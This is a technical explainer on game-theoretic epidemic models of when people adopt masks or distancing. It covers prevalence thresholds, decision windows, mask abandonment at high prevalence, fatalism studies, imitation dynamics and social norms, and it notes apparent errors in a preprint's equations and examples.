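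Under ordering (iv), people would put on a mask and then take it off as prevalence rises. This ordering occurs in a narrow band of mask quality when the cost of distancing, C_SD, is 8.5. The band widens as C_SD increases, and at C_SD = 9.9 it runs from 4.79 to 7.61. Another set of values in the preprint (β = 15, C_I = 50, C_FC = 10 and C_SD = 45) gives a band from 7.84 to 8.65. In each of these cases, distancing for one window has to be nearly as bad as having the disease.

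### Worked examples

The table gives the procedure's results for seven pairs of distancing cost and mask quality, all with β = 10, C_I = 10 and C_FC = 1. Six are the parameter sets the preprint uses in its simulations, and the row with β_FC = 7.5 is not from the preprint.

| C_SD | β_FC | I1 | I2 | I3 | I4 | Ordering | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 1.2% | above 100% | (ii) | mask from 1.2% to 10.5%, distancing above |
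| 2 | 4 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 56.7% | (ii) | mask from 1.9% to 2.6%, distancing above |
| 2 | 5 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 43.7% | (i) | distancing above 2.2% |
| 2 | 8.5 | 2.2% | 1.2% | none | none | (iii) | distancing above 2.2% |
| 8.5 | 7 | 19.0% | 19.8% | 5.2% | 22.9% | (ii) | mask from 5.2% to 19.8%, distancing above |
| 8.5 | 7.5 | 19.0% | 18.5% | 8.1% | 15.7% | (iv) | mask from 8.1% to 15.7%, distancing above 19.0% |
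| 8.5 | 8.5 | 19.0% | 16.3% | none | none | (iii) | distancing above 19.0% |

Taking no measure is best at every prevalence that the last column leaves out. In the row with β_FC = 7.5, this includes prevalences between 15.7% and 19.0%.

When distancing lowers the payoff only slightly, the range of prevalence in which a mask is the best choice shrinks quickly as masks become less effective. The range is more than nine percentage points wide at β_FC = 1, less than one point wide at β_FC = 4, and gone at β_FC = 5. People who can distance with so little loss never prefer even a mask that halves the transmission rate.

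With β_FC = 7.5, the mask is best between 8.1% and 15.7% prevalence, but by very little. Its advantage over no measure is greatest at 11.5%, where it is 0.055 units, or about half a percent of the cost of infection. People would need to know their risk precisely to act on such a small difference.

For C_SD = 8.5 and β_FC = 8.5, the preprint reports that people adopt no measures. By the thresholds, however, distancing is the best choice when prevalence is above 19.0%. In the plain SIR model with these parameters, prevalence peaks at 23.3%, so it would exceed 19.0% only briefly around the peak.

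### An example that does not match its label

The preprint uses C_SD = 8.5 and β_FC = 7 to illustrate ordering (iv), in which people would stop wearing masks before distancing becomes worthwhile. For these values, however, its own formulas give I3 = 0.052, I1 = 0.190, I2 = 0.198 and I4 = 0.229, which is ordering (ii). People would therefore switch directly from masks to distancing at a prevalence of 19.8%. At 19.4%, for instance, the expected losses are 8.43 with a mask, 8.50 with distancing and 8.56 with no measure.

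A small change in any one of three parameters would produce the ordering that the preprint describes. β_FC could be between 7.31 and 7.61, C_FC between 1.15 and 1.31, or C_SD between 8.99 and 10. The mismatch is easy to overlook in a simulation because both orderings lead people to use masks and not distancing as long as prevalence stays below 19%. Anyone reproducing the example should check its parameters against the December 2024 PNAS version, and can see the gap by using β_FC = 7.5.

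The preprint's appendix also seems to swap the labels (iii) and (iv) when it discusses people who respond perfectly to prevalence. It groups ordering (iii) with the cases in which people rely on masks, although nobody ever prefers a mask under that ordering. It groups ordering (iv) with the cases in which distancing comes first, although I3 is the lowest threshold under that ordering. Exchanging the two labels makes the passage correct.

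### When distancing costs more than the disease

If C_SD equals or exceeds C_I, the formula for I1 requires the logarithm of zero or of a negative number, so no threshold exists. Distancing is then not worthwhile even if infection is certain without it, because distancing brings a certain loss of C_SD, and the worst possible loss without precautions is C_I.

I2 can still exist in this case. With C_SD = 10.5 and β_FC = 5, it is −0.2 × ln 0.05 = 59.9%, and distancing is better than a mask above that prevalence. But taking no measure is better than both there, so I2 doesn't affect the choice. At 70% prevalence, the losses are 9.99 with no measure, 10.5 with distancing and 10.70 with a mask. I2 also disappears once C_SD reaches C_I + C_FC, which is 11 here.

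Distancing is never the best choice here, so people choose between wearing a mask and taking no measure. A mask with β_FC = 5 is best when prevalence is between 2.4% and 43.7%, and one with β_FC = 7.5 is best between 8.1% and 15.7%. Above those ranges, taking no measure is always best.

I1 rises continuously as the cost of distancing approaches the cost of infection. With C_I = 10, I1 is 19.0% at a cost of 8.5, 46% at 9.9 and 69% at 9.99. Distancing stops mattering in practice at a cost above 9.03, because I1 is then higher than the 23.3% at which the plain epidemic peaks.

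### What moves the thresholds

The ordering depends only on C_SD/C_I, C_FC/C_I and β_FC/β. If β changes but β_FC/β doesn't, all the thresholds change by the same factor. Someone with twice as many contacts has a β of 20 instead of 10 and reaches every threshold at half the prevalence. With C_SD = 2 and a mask that cuts the transmission rate by 60%, this person would put on a mask at 0.95% prevalence instead of 1.9%, and switch to distancing at 1.3% instead of 2.6%.

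*Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics* (2024) finds the same pattern in a network model, where people differ in their number of contacts and can catch the disease again after recovering. People with more contacts adopt protection at a lower level of infection, so at intermediate levels only the best-connected people protect themselves. The paper also notes that the same equations describe an authority that restricts people with a given number of contacts whenever infection exceeds that group's threshold.

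Dartmouth says people in Glaubitz and Fu's model choose based on how serious and how widespread they think the disease is. The formulas represent seriousness as C_I, and changing it can alter the order of measures as well as the prevalences at which people switch. In the example with a gap (C_SD = 8.5 and β_FC = 7.5), if people come to see infection as twice as bad, C_I rises from 10 to 20. A mask is then best from 2.5% to 6.3% prevalence, and distancing is best above that. The gap disappears, and distancing begins at about a third of its former prevalence.

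The thresholds also depend on the length of the decision window, which the modeller chooses. Halving the window halves the number of contacts and the cost of each measure, but the cost of an infection stays the same. For low-cost distancing, I1 barely changes, falling from 2.2% to 2.1%. For distancing that cost 8.5 over the full window, I1 falls from 19.0% to 11.1%. If β_FC is 7.5 at the original window length, the gap also disappears in the halved window, and a mask is best from 5.0% to 12.5%. Results that rely on high-cost distancing should therefore justify the chosen window, and β = 10 has no meaning unless the modeller states the length of one unit of time.

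*Expanded Game Theory Predictions of Adherence to Multiple Nonpharmaceutical Interventions*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis (Aepli, 2026), gives players a similar choice between no measure, a weak measure with a small burden, and a strong measure with a larger burden. In that game, people may choose the weaker measure at a fixed prevalence even though this lowers the average payoff. This cannot happen in Glaubitz and Fu's game, because at a fixed prevalence each person's current payoff does not depend on what others choose. When everyone picks their best strategy, the average current payoff is therefore as high as possible.

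## When higher prevalence makes a face covering less attractive

In Glaubitz and Fu's game, a mask reduces its wearer's risk of infection most at moderate prevalence. In the running example (β = 10), a mask that halves the transmission rate lowers the risk of infection over one window from 75% to 50% at 13.9% prevalence, a reduction of 25 percentage points. At 50% prevalence, it lowers the risk from 99.3% to 91.8%, a reduction of only 7.5 points. If the mask costs a tenth as much as an infection, it must lower the risk by more than 10 points to be worth wearing, so a person does better without it at 50% prevalence. The benefit equals the cost at 43.7% prevalence, the upper threshold I4.

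A mask halves the number of contacts that could infect its wearer, but at high prevalence the remaining contacts are still likely to be enough. At 50% prevalence, an unmasked person has on average five such contacts per window and a wearer has 2.5, when one or two would be enough to infect either of them. The gap between their risks narrows at high prevalence because the unmasked person's risk is already close to 100% and can't rise much further. When prevalence rises from 30% to 31%, for example, the unmasked person's risk rises by 0.5 percentage points and the wearer's by 1.1.

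At such prevalences a mask mostly delays infection. With half the population infected, an unmasked person in the running example catches the disease after 0.2 units of time on average, and a wearer after 0.4. If the unit is a month, these are six and twelve days. An infection lowers the payoff by C_I whenever in the window it happens, so the payoff doesn't reflect the benefit of the extra six days. Someone who expected a vaccine, or less crowded hospitals next month, would value the delay, so their I4 would be higher.

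In the running example, prevalence in the plain epidemic peaks at 23.3%, so it never reaches the upper threshold, I4, for most masks. At this cost, I4 is above the peak for any mask that removes more than about 30% of the transmission rate.

### Why distancing has no upper threshold

People abandon a measure at high prevalence only if it lets some of the risk through. Distancing removes the whole risk, which only grows with prevalence, so it stays better than taking no measure at every prevalence above I1. This holds even though the risk of someone who takes no measure levels off just as it does when the alternative is a face covering.

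To see this, let distancing leave a transmission rate β_SD. Its payoff becomes −C_SD − C_I(1 − exp(−β_SD I)), and it pays the same as no measure when

exp(−β_SD I) − exp(−βI) = C_SD/C_I

This is the mask equation with different labels, so distancing now has a lower and an upper threshold too. At the upper one the second exponential is usually close to zero, which leaves

I ≈ (1/β_SD) ln(C_I/C_SD)

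The upper threshold grows without limit as β_SD approaches zero, and perfect protection has no upper threshold. With β = 10, C_I = 10 and C_SD = 2, the formula gives 161% for β_SD = 1, which no epidemic can reach. It gives 80% for β_SD = 2 and 54% for β_SD = 3 (the exact value is 52.8%). Low-cost distancing therefore has an upper threshold below 100% only if it leaves more than about 16% of the transmission rate in place.

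High-cost distancing is far more sensitive to prevalence. If it has a cost of 8.5 and reduces the transmission rate to 3% of its usual value, it is worthwhile only when prevalence is between 25.9% and 52.0%. Nobody in the running example would use it, because prevalence peaks at 23.3% without protection.

An upper threshold also requires the risk of infection to saturate. In *Individual costs and societal benefits of interventions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Traulsen, Levin and Saad-Roy (2023) use payoffs proportional to risk and conclude that everyone does best to follow a measure when the risk is very high compared with the measure's cost. They add payoffs over many encounters and note that this is reasonable only while the risk of infection is not too high, because a person who has probably already caught the disease cares less about the next encounter. People are in that situation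 when prevalence is above I4.

### The length of the decision window

Whether prevalence ever reaches I4 depends heavily on how far ahead people look. Suppose that β is 0.5 a day, a mask halves it, and wearing the mask for a day is 0.5% as bad as an infection. A person who considers only one day at a time finds the mask worthwhile above 2.0% prevalence, and I4 is more than 2,000%. Even if everyone else were infectious, the mask would lower that day's risk of infection from 39.3% to 22.1%, a reduction of 17 points, while wearing it would be as bad as half a point of risk.

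If the same person weighs 30 days at once, with the disease, the mask and its daily cost unchanged, the transmission rates per window become 15 and 7.5, and the cost of the mask becomes 15% of the cost of infection. Wearing the mask is worthwhile from 2.7% prevalence up to 22.6%, and above that the person leaves it off.

| Decision window | Cost of the mask, as a share of the cost of infection | Mask pays from | Mask pays up to |
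|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 2.0% | above 100% |
| 7 days | 3.5% | 2.1% | above 100% |
| 14 days | 7% | 2.3% | 73.7% |
| 30 days | 15% | 2.7% | 22.6% |
| 40 days | 20% | 3.2% | 12.9% |

As the window lengthens to a month, the lower threshold hardly changes, but the upper one falls from well above 100% to the prevalence of an ordinary epidemic peak, dropping below 100% at about 11 days. The two thresholds meet at 5.5% when the window is 50 days, and for longer windows the mask is not worth wearing at any prevalence.

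A longer window adds up the daily costs of the mask but still counts the cost of infection only once. This is partly an artefact. The payoff includes the mask's cost for all 30 days, even those after an infection, when the mask no longer protects its wearer. If that cost stops at infection, its expected total falls as prevalence rises, and the upper threshold for the 30-day window rises from 22.6% to 39.9%. The payoff also assumes that people keep one strategy for the whole window. In Glaubitz and Fu's model people can switch at any moment, so someone who dislikes the mask today does not have to decide about the next 29 days. A modeller who reports that people give up masks at high prevalence should show that the result holds for a shorter window.

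Long windows do describe people who think they will be infected sooner or later. Nardin, Miller and colleagues modelled them in *Planning horizon affects prophylactic decision-making and epidemic dynamics*. Each person assumes that prevalence will stay at its current level, estimates how many time steps they would spend healthy, ill and recovered before a planning horizon, and adds up the payoffs with and without protection. In the mild one of their two invented diseases, a healthy person gets 1 per step, or 0.95 with protection, an ill person gets 0.6, and a recovered person gets 1 again. The illness lasts about eight steps, so it lowers the total payoff by roughly 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, while protection lowers it by 0.05 per step. Using protection for 64 steps therefore lowers the payoff by as much as the illness would.

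In simulations of this disease by Nardin and colleagues, people with a horizon of 30 steps protected themselves, but those with a horizon of one step or 90 steps never did. With a horizon of one step, the cost of protection is immediate and most of the illness falls beyond the horizon. Protection therefore appeals only to people with a horizon in between. Nardin and colleagues describe those who look furthest ahead as preferring to "get it over with". For some horizons and qualities of protection, their model has two switching points, like I3 and I4, and people protect themselves only when prevalence is between them.

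In this model, recovered people are immune and no longer need protection, so an early infection gives them more time without a mask. In Glaubitz and Fu's payoffs, recovery has no value, and a person above I4 gives up the mask only because it fails too often. Both motives get stronger as the window lengthens. *Adaptive human behavior in epidemics*, which models how people cut their contacts when some infections cause no symptoms, shows that the share of the population that catches the disease is lowest when people plan 20 to 25 days ahead.

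### Abandoning protection against a disease that keeps coming back

Liu, Zheng and colleagues apply the upper threshold to a disease that never dies out. They use the SIS model, in which people become susceptible again when they recover. Prevalence settles at a constant level at which new infections balance recoveries. Without precautions that level is 1 − γ/β, so with R₀ = 2 half the population is infected at any given time.

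Susceptible people choose between one imperfect measure and no measure. The payoffs are those of the mask and no measure in Glaubitz and Fu's game, with the misjudgement factor and the social pressure term described earlier. The social pressure term has weight η. The share p of susceptible people who use the measure changes by imitation, rising when the measure has the higher payoff and falling when it has the lower one.

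In their main example the measure halves the transmission rate and costs a sixth as much as an infection, η is only 0.001, and people judge the infection rate correctly. The recovery rate is 1, so the decision window is as long as the average infection, and β equals R₀. (Liu, Zheng and colleagues plot the infection rate per contact, which is a tenth of β because each person has ten contacts per unit of time.)

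The thresholds follow from asking whether a lone adopter would gain when nobody else protects themselves. Prevalence is then 1 − 1/β, and multiplying by β gives β − 1 infectious contacts per window. Adopting pays if

exp(−(β − 1)/2) − exp(−(β − 1)) > (C_FC + 2η)/C_I

where the term 2η is the social penalty for being the only one. The two sides are equal at β = 1.48 and β = 4.10. The same test for a population in which everyone adopts, and a single person considers stopping, gives 2.47 and 5.11. The long-run outcomes, worked out from these formulas, are as follows.

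| R₀ | Susceptible people who use the measure | Share of the population infected |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | none | 0 |
| 1 to 1.48 | none | rises from 0 to 32% |
| 1.48 to 2.47 | a growing share | falls from 32% to 19% |
| 2.47 to 4.10 | all | rises from 19% to 51% |
| 4.10 to 5.11 | all or none | 51% to 61%, or 76% to 80% |
| above 5.11 | none | above 80% |

In the third row of the table, a more contagious disease infects fewer people. While only some people use the measure, prevalence has to stay at the level where using it and not using it have the same payoff, and that level falls as β rises. Earlier work had found this effect, but the collapse in adoption further down the table is new. If few people use the measure at the start, adoption drops from 100% to zero as R₀ passes 4.10, and the infected share jumps from 51% to 76%.

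The collapse is sudden because each person who gives up the measure raises everyone's exposure, which pushes the others further above their upper threshold. When R₀ is between 4.10 and 5.11, both outcomes are stable, and the population's starting point determines which one it reaches. At R₀ = 4.5, 56% of people are infected if all susceptible people protect themselves, and the measure then lowers a person's risk over one window by 20 percentage points, more than the 16.7 needed to make it worthwhile. If nobody protects themselves, 78% are infected and the measure would lower that risk by only 14 points. No individual then has a reason to start using it, although everyone would lose less if all susceptible people did.

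Liu, Zheng and colleagues also derive how large the payoff loss from infection must be for abandonment to be possible. When the social term is negligible, their condition reduces to the previous section's test for whether a mask is ever worth wearing. So in this model, if people would adopt an imperfect measure at some transmission rate, they would give it up at a higher one. This does not hold for perfect protection, because the equation then has at most one solution.

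A collapse at 76% prevalence depends on rapid reinfection. A person who takes no precautions in that state stays healthy for about a third of the length of an infection before catching the disease again, or a little over two days if people are infectious for a week. Influenza and COVID-19 do not behave like this, because recovery brings at least some months of immunity. In the SIR model with R₀ = 4.1, an epidemic without precautions peaks at 41% prevalence, where the measure would still be worth using. Such an epidemic crosses the upper threshold, at 53% prevalence, only if R₀ is above about 5.9. Hethcote's estimates of R₀ are in that range for measles and just below it for smallpox and polio.

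The collapse also depends on the window. If the infection lasts a week and people weigh one day at a time at the same cost per day, the collapse in the SIS model moves from R₀ = 4.1 to about 53, which is higher than for any known disease. Liu, Zheng and colleagues show that the collapse occurs over a wide range of costs and levels of protection, and that better protection or a more serious disease postpones it, but they do not vary the window. Their parameters do not describe a particular disease, and their result is best read as showing that giving up protection can become self-sustaining in a population.

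### Overestimated risk, cycles and networks

Liu, Zheng and colleagues use the misjudgement factor to ask whether frightening people helps. In their example, where R₀ is 2.3, prevalence is about 21% when people judge their risk correctly. As people come to overestimate the infection rate, more of them adopt the measure, and prevalence falls to 13% when they overestimate the rate by a factor of 1.6. At a factor of 2.4, however, a population that starts with few adopters abandons the measure, and prevalence jumps to 57%. People then believe they have a 96% chance of infection without the measure and a 79% chance with it, so they see little reason to adopt it. For a highly contagious disease, underestimating the infection rate can help instead. With R₀ = 5, people who judge the rate correctly may give up the measure, while people who underestimate it by a quarter protect themselves.

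The authors conclude that aggressive health campaigns can backfire, especially when the true infection rate is high. Their formulas suggest a milder conclusion, that this is mainly a danger when people have not yet begun to protect themselves. If everyone already uses the measure when the campaign starts, prevalence in the first example is only 13%, and people would stop only if they overestimated the infection rate by a factor of about ten.

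Stronger social influence produces a different instability. When R₀ = 1.8, infection lowers a person's payoff seven times as much as the measure does, and the pull towards the majority is weak (η = 0.001), adoption and prevalence swing a few times and then settle, with about 21% infected. At η = 0.1 they never settle. People adopt the measure as infections rise and drop it as infections fall, in a cycle of constant height and period. This change from a steady state to a permanent cycle is called a Hopf bifurcation.

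As η increases further, the cycles lengthen and each peak lasts longer, because the population spends more time near the state in which nobody uses the measure. When η is above about 0.27, the population stays there, because the cost of the measure and the disapproval of everyone else would together outweigh the protection for the first adopters. When infection is more serious, cycles begin at a lower η and adoption persists up to a higher one. The cycles continue indefinitely partly because the model is SIS, so people become susceptible again when they recover. In an SIR epidemic, immunity would eventually end the cycles.

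Liu, Zheng and colleagues also simulated 2,000 people on two networks with an average of ten contacts each. When everyone has exactly ten, adoption collapses as abruptly as in a mixed population. On a network where a few people have very many contacts and most have few, adoption still rises and then falls as the infection rate increases, but gradually. At a given prevalence the best-connected people have the most exposures, so they reach the upper threshold first and stop, while people with few contacts still gain from the measure. As the previous section noted, the best-connected are also the first to adopt. When they stop, the people most able to spread the disease are unprotected. Liu, Zheng and colleagues suggest directing interventions at the groups that no longer have a motive to adopt the measure.

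### Fatalism

In economics, Kremer (1996) applied the same reasoning to AIDS in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*. The paper argued that a higher risk of HIV leads people with few sexual partners to have fewer still, but may make people with many partners fatalistic, so that they cut back only slightly or even have more. The people still looking for partners are then more likely to be infected, which raises the risk further. Kremer found that this feedback can give a society several possible long-run levels of infection, and that early public health efforts may steer it to a lower one. Initial adoption plays a similar role in the model of Liu, Zheng and colleagues.

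Kerwin's *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* (2022) sets out and tests a simple version of the argument. If each unprotected act carries a perceived risk x, the chance of infection after n acts is 1 − (1 − x)^n. Some of these acts have already happened or will happen whatever the person decides. When x is small, a rise in x makes further acts more dangerous, and people cut back. When x is large, a further rise mostly leads people to believe that they are already infected or will be, so another act adds less risk. The turning point is at x = 1 − exp(−1/n), which is 63% when n is 1 and 22% when n is 4.

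At the turning point, a person would have caught the disease exactly once on average if repeat infections were possible. Similarly, the weakest masks in the previous section help most when a person has about one infectious contact per window. The mathematics is the same, but people lose hope for different reasons. In Glaubitz and Fu's game, people know they are still susceptible, so past exposure doesn't matter, and only the contacts that a mask will let through can discourage them from wearing one.

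Kerwin ran a field experiment in 2012 in 70 villages in southern Malawi, where people greatly overestimated the risk of catching HIV. The median person in the comparison group thought that a single unprotected sex act with a random partner carried a 40% risk. In half the villages, interviewers explained that the risk of catching HIV from an infected regular partner is about 10% a year. They reinterviewed 1,292 people one to four months later. People in the comparison villages put the risk per act with an infected partner at 74% on average, and people in the villages that had received the explanation put it 38 percentage points lower.

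If people are ordinarily cautious, those who learn that the risk is lower should have more sex, and activity did rise by about 15% in nine-tenths of the sample. Among the tenth with the highest initial beliefs about the risk, it fell by 49%. The fall was larger among people who had been more sexually active before, as the argument implies, and more of the fatalistic group reported taking an HIV test. Their turning point seems to lie above 80%, higher than the formula predicts, and the change is abrupt. Kerwin suggests that people may think in terms of being "exposed enough", with a sharp line between safe and doomed.

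This is good evidence that fatalism exists, but the group that reacted fatalistically numbers about 130 people, and their behaviour is self-reported. Interviewers assigned the information by village but did not assign initial beliefs, so the fatalistic tenth may differ from the rest in other ways. Kerwin adjusts for many of these differences, and the result holds. It may not extend to other diseases, though. HIV is incurable and people can carry it unknowingly for years, which makes the thought "I must have it already" plausible. Few people would think that for long about a disease that causes symptoms within a week.

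Kerwin nonetheless names COVID-19 as a possible case and cites a survey experiment by Akesson and colleagues. They questioned 3,610 people online in the United States and Britain in the last week of March 2020. They told one group that an infected person typically infects two others, told a second group that the number is five, and gave a third group no figure. Both numbers were within the range of expert estimates at the time. Before being told anything, participants guessed 28 on average. Afterwards the average guess was 21 in the group told two, 26 in the group told five and 29 in the group given no figure.

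Comparing the two informed groups, Akesson and colleagues estimate that people become 0.5 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid meeting people at high risk for each additional person they believe a case infects. The estimated drop for frequent handwashing is 0.26 points, and they found no clear effect on working from home. They also found that believing a case infects more people made respondents less optimistic about the future.

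The two messages produced average beliefs that differed by five people, so the difference in stated willingness to avoid high-risk people is only around 2.5 points. The answers are intentions, given in the first weeks of a pandemic. Staying away from vulnerable people also protects them more than it protects the person deciding, so a rise in that person's own risk explains only part of the effect.

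Kerwin objects that if fatalism comes from saturating risk, only people who already think infection very likely should take less care when the risk seems higher, as in Malawi. Akesson and colleagues' own model makes the same prediction. In one version, where the risk of going out and the risk that remains at home respond equally to how contagious the disease is, people become fatalistic only if they believe the chance of infection is at least 75%. Yet when they divided their sample by initial belief, the estimated effects were negative in nearly every group and too imprecise to tell the groups apart. Something other than saturating risk may therefore have produced the average effect.

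Fatalism, in the psychological sense, is one possible explanation. *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* defines it as the belief that one's actions have little or no effect on important outcomes, and treats it partly as a trait and partly as a response to circumstances. *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* describes an American experiment by Hayes and Clerk in which a text calling the pandemic unstoppable increased fatalism and a text about effective joint efforts reduced it. More fearful people were more fatalistic in Switzerland but not in Israel.

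In the game, someone who thinks that precautions make little difference believes that β_FC is close to β. I3 and I4 then do not exist, and the person goes without a mask at 1% prevalence as well as at 50%. Someone who calculates correctly and finds the risk overwhelming wears a mask at moderate prevalence and takes it off only above I4. Neither would be wearing a mask at the height of an epidemic, so a survey taken then would need a question about what they did a month earlier to tell them apart.

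## Choosing how people decide

Prevalence thresholds show which measure has the highest payoff. How many people use it depends on how often they reconsider and what they base their choice on. The simplest assumption is that everyone always uses the best measure, so all susceptible people put on a mask as soon as prevalence passes I3. Glaubitz and Fu assume instead that people copy those who are doing better. Other modellers assume that people care what most others do, or that they plan for the whole epidemic. With the same costs and prevalence, these assumptions can lead to very different behaviour.

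### Copying what pays

*Social Dilemma of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* uses replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory in which strategies with higher payoffs spread and those with lower payoffs decline. In the usual derivation, each susceptible person compares payoffs, at rate ω, with another susceptible person chosen at random. If the other person's payoff is higher by d, the first person copies their strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−κd)). With κ = 5, the value in most of the preprint's simulations, this probability is 50% when the payoffs are equal, 62% when d is 0.1 and 99.3% when d is 1.

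Let x_SD, x_FC and x_NSD be the shares of susceptible people who distance, wear a mask and take no measure. People who take no measure compare themselves with mask wearers at rate ω x_FC x_NSD, and mask wearers compare themselves with them at the same rate. If the payoff from wearing a mask is higher by d, people who take no measure switch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−κd)) and mask wearers switch with probability 1/(1 + exp(κd)). The first probability minus the second is tanh(κd/2), which follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 as d increases and is zero when d is zero. The net rate of switching from no measure to masks is therefore ω x_FC x_NSD tanh(κd/2).

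Three payoff differences are enough for the whole system. They are the advantage of distancing over a mask (A), of distancing over no measure (B) and of a mask over no measure (D):

A = C_FC − C_SD + C_I(1 − exp(−β_FC I))

B = −C_SD + C_I(1 − exp(−βI))

D = −C_FC + C_I(exp(−β_FC I) − exp(−βI))

The shares then change as follows:

dx_SD/dt = ω x_SD x_FC tanh(κA/2) + ω x_SD x_NSD tanh(κB/2)

dx_FC/dt = −ω x_SD x_FC tanh(κA/2) + ω x_FC x_NSD tanh(κD/2)

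dx_NSD/dt = −ω x_SD x_NSD tanh(κB/2) − ω x_FC x_NSD tanh(κD/2)

Each term appears twice with opposite signs, so the three shares always add up to 1. A is zero at I2, B is zero at I1, and D is zero at I3 and I4.

The system printed in the preprint appears to contain two errors. In the equation for face coverings, the comparison with distancing omits C_SD, so masks lose users to distancing even where a mask has the higher payoff. In the equation for no measure, the comparison with distancing has β_FC where it should have β. With C_SD = 2 and β_FC = 4, this second error raises the prevalence at which people switch from no measure to distancing from 2.2% to 5.6%, while the equation for distancing still has the correct 2.2%. Between those two prevalences, no measure and distancing would each gain users from the other. The three printed equations should sum to zero but do not. It is safer to write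 the system from the payoff differences, as above.

The corrected equations still leave out one effect. Unmasked people catch the disease faster than mask wearers, so the share of mask wearers among those still susceptible rises even if nobody switches. Including this effect adds x_FC I(βx_NSD + β_FC x_FC − β_FC) to the mask equation and corresponding terms to the other two. In the running example, if half of susceptible people wear masks with β_FC = 5 and ω and κ are both 5, the extra term is about 5% as large as the effect of switching when prevalence is 5%, and about 20% as large when prevalence is 20%. The extra term matters more when people rarely reconsider their choice.

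### How often and how sharply people react

The responsiveness ω is the number of comparisons a person makes per unit of time. The preprint usually sets it to 5 per month, or one comparison every six days. When ω is zero, nobody changes strategy. As it grows, the population follows changes in prevalence with less delay.

The rationality κ sets how strongly people respond to a difference in payoff. When κ is zero, people copy each other at random and the flows cancel, so the shares stay constant. When κ is very large, tanh is close to 1 or −1 for almost any difference, so mask-wearing spreads about as fast when its payoff is slightly higher as when it is much higher. For small κ, tanh(κd/2) is close to κd/2, and the equations reduce to the textbook replicator equation, in which the growth rate of each strategy's share is proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In that case,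 ω and κ affect the dynamics only through their product ωκ.

Since κ multiplies a payoff difference, doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling κ. A value of κ therefore means little unless the modeller also gives the cost of infection.

Glaubitz and Fu show that if both parameters grow without limit, the population holds prevalence at the lower of I1 and I3 until it reaches herd immunity. Infections fall as soon as people react to a rise above this threshold and rise again as soon as people relax. When the parameters are finite, people react late.

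The delay can be long. Suppose that 1% of susceptible people wear masks with β_FC = 5, the rest take no precautions, and prevalence stays at 5%. The payoff from wearing a mask is then 0.72 higher than the payoff from not wearing one. With ω and κ both 5, half of susceptible people wear masks after 0.97 units of time, or about a month. Early in an epidemic without precautions, prevalence doubles more than eight times in that period.

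The tanh function also limits the influence of large payoff differences. At 10% prevalence with C_SD = 2 and β_FC = 4, the payoff for distancing is 4.3 higher than for no measure, and the payoff for a mask is 2.0 higher. If almost everyone is taking no measure, distancing and masks spread at practically the same rate, because tanh is close to its maximum for both. Distancing outcompetes masks only later, when both measures are common enough for distancers and mask wearers to compare themselves with one another.

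Under imitation, then, a threshold marks the prevalence at which a strategy starts to gain or lose users. It gives no guide to how many people are using the strategy at that moment. *Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible type COVID-19 spread with collective effects* reduces this to one line, in which the share C of people who cooperate by avoiding transmission follows

dC/dt = C(1 − C)(I − T)

Cooperation spreads when prevalence is above T and declines when it is below. T is an assumed parameter in the model, but the replicator equation gives the same form when κ is small, risk is proportional to prevalence, and people choose between distancing and no measure. T is then C_SD/(βC_I), which is 2% for low-cost distancing in the running example.

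### When nobody is left to copy

Imitation is an appealing assumption because people need only see what others do and have some idea of how well it is working. They do not have to solve an equation or forecast the epidemic. The delay it introduces is also plausible.

The main weakness is that a strategy nobody uses can never return, because it gains users in proportion to the number it already has. A strategy that few people use can return, but only slowly. If half of susceptible people wear masks when infections disappear, and ω and κ are both 5, only about one in 19,000 still wears one after two units of time. If prevalence then jumps to 5%, it takes another two units for masks to return to half the population. A longer quiet period makes the response to the next wave slower, although real people keep their masks and remember what they are for.

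The preprint's description of the decision also fits the equations poorly. It describes people as updating through "a simple introspection" of costs, but someone who works out alone that a mask is worthwhile does not need to meet a mask wearer first, as the equations require. A modeller can fix this by letting a small fraction of people choose at random, or by replacing imitation with a rule that people move towards each measure at a rate that depends only on its payoff.

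People also learn from experience. In *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment*, participants chose whether to protect themselves against a virtual disease. They did so more often when protection was cheaper and when reported prevalence was higher, as the payoffs predict. But those who had caught the disease more often while unprotected were also more likely to protect themselves later. Glaubitz and Fu's game can't include this effect, because anyone who has caught the disease is immune and no longer chooses. The experiment also found that reported prevalence had a stronger effect late in an epidemic than early, whereas ω and κ are constant in the game.

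### Doing what most people do

Going without a mask in a full train carriage feels different when everyone else is wearing one. *Vaccination and collective action under social norms* (Morsky, 2024) models this as a social penalty that grows with the distance between a person's choice and the average choice. The model is about vaccination, but the same term applies directly to masks.

Let m be the share of susceptible people who wear a mask, and leave distancing out. A wearer bears a social cost of θ(1 − m)² and a non-wearer one of θm², so θ is what a person loses by being the only one to deviate. The difference between the two costs is θ(1 − 2m), and a mask pays more than no measure if

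C_I(exp(−β_FC I) − exp(−βI)) > C_FC + θ(1 − 2m)

A mask's protection has to be worth C_FC + θ for someone to put one on when nobody else does, but only C_FC − θ for people to keep wearing one when everyone does. The norm therefore makes the prevalence at which masks spread higher than the prevalence at which people drop them. With β = 10, β_FC = 5, C_I = 10 and C_FC = 1, the ranges are as follows.

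| Social cost θ | Masks spread from zero when prevalence is | Everyone keeps wearing masks when prevalence is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% to 43.7% | 2.4% to 43.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% to 33.9% | 1.1% to 58.8% |
| 1 | 6.5% to 25.7% | at any level |

With θ = 0.5, mask wearing starts to spread when prevalence rises to 4.1%, and people give it up only when prevalence falls to 1.1%. Between those values, what people do depends on what they were doing before, which is called hysteresis. At 3%, mask wearing spreads if more than about 30% of susceptible people already wear masks and dies out otherwise. There is also hysteresis at high prevalence, where people abandon masks above 58.8% and resume only below 33.9%. When θ is above 1.5, nobody starts wearing a mask, because this mask is worth only 2.5 units even at its most useful.

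The thresholds remain sharp in this model, but a modeller now has to know the history of the epidemic as well as the prevalence. Adding distancing would give each pair of strategies its own range of prevalence in which history matters.

### Tipping points in practice

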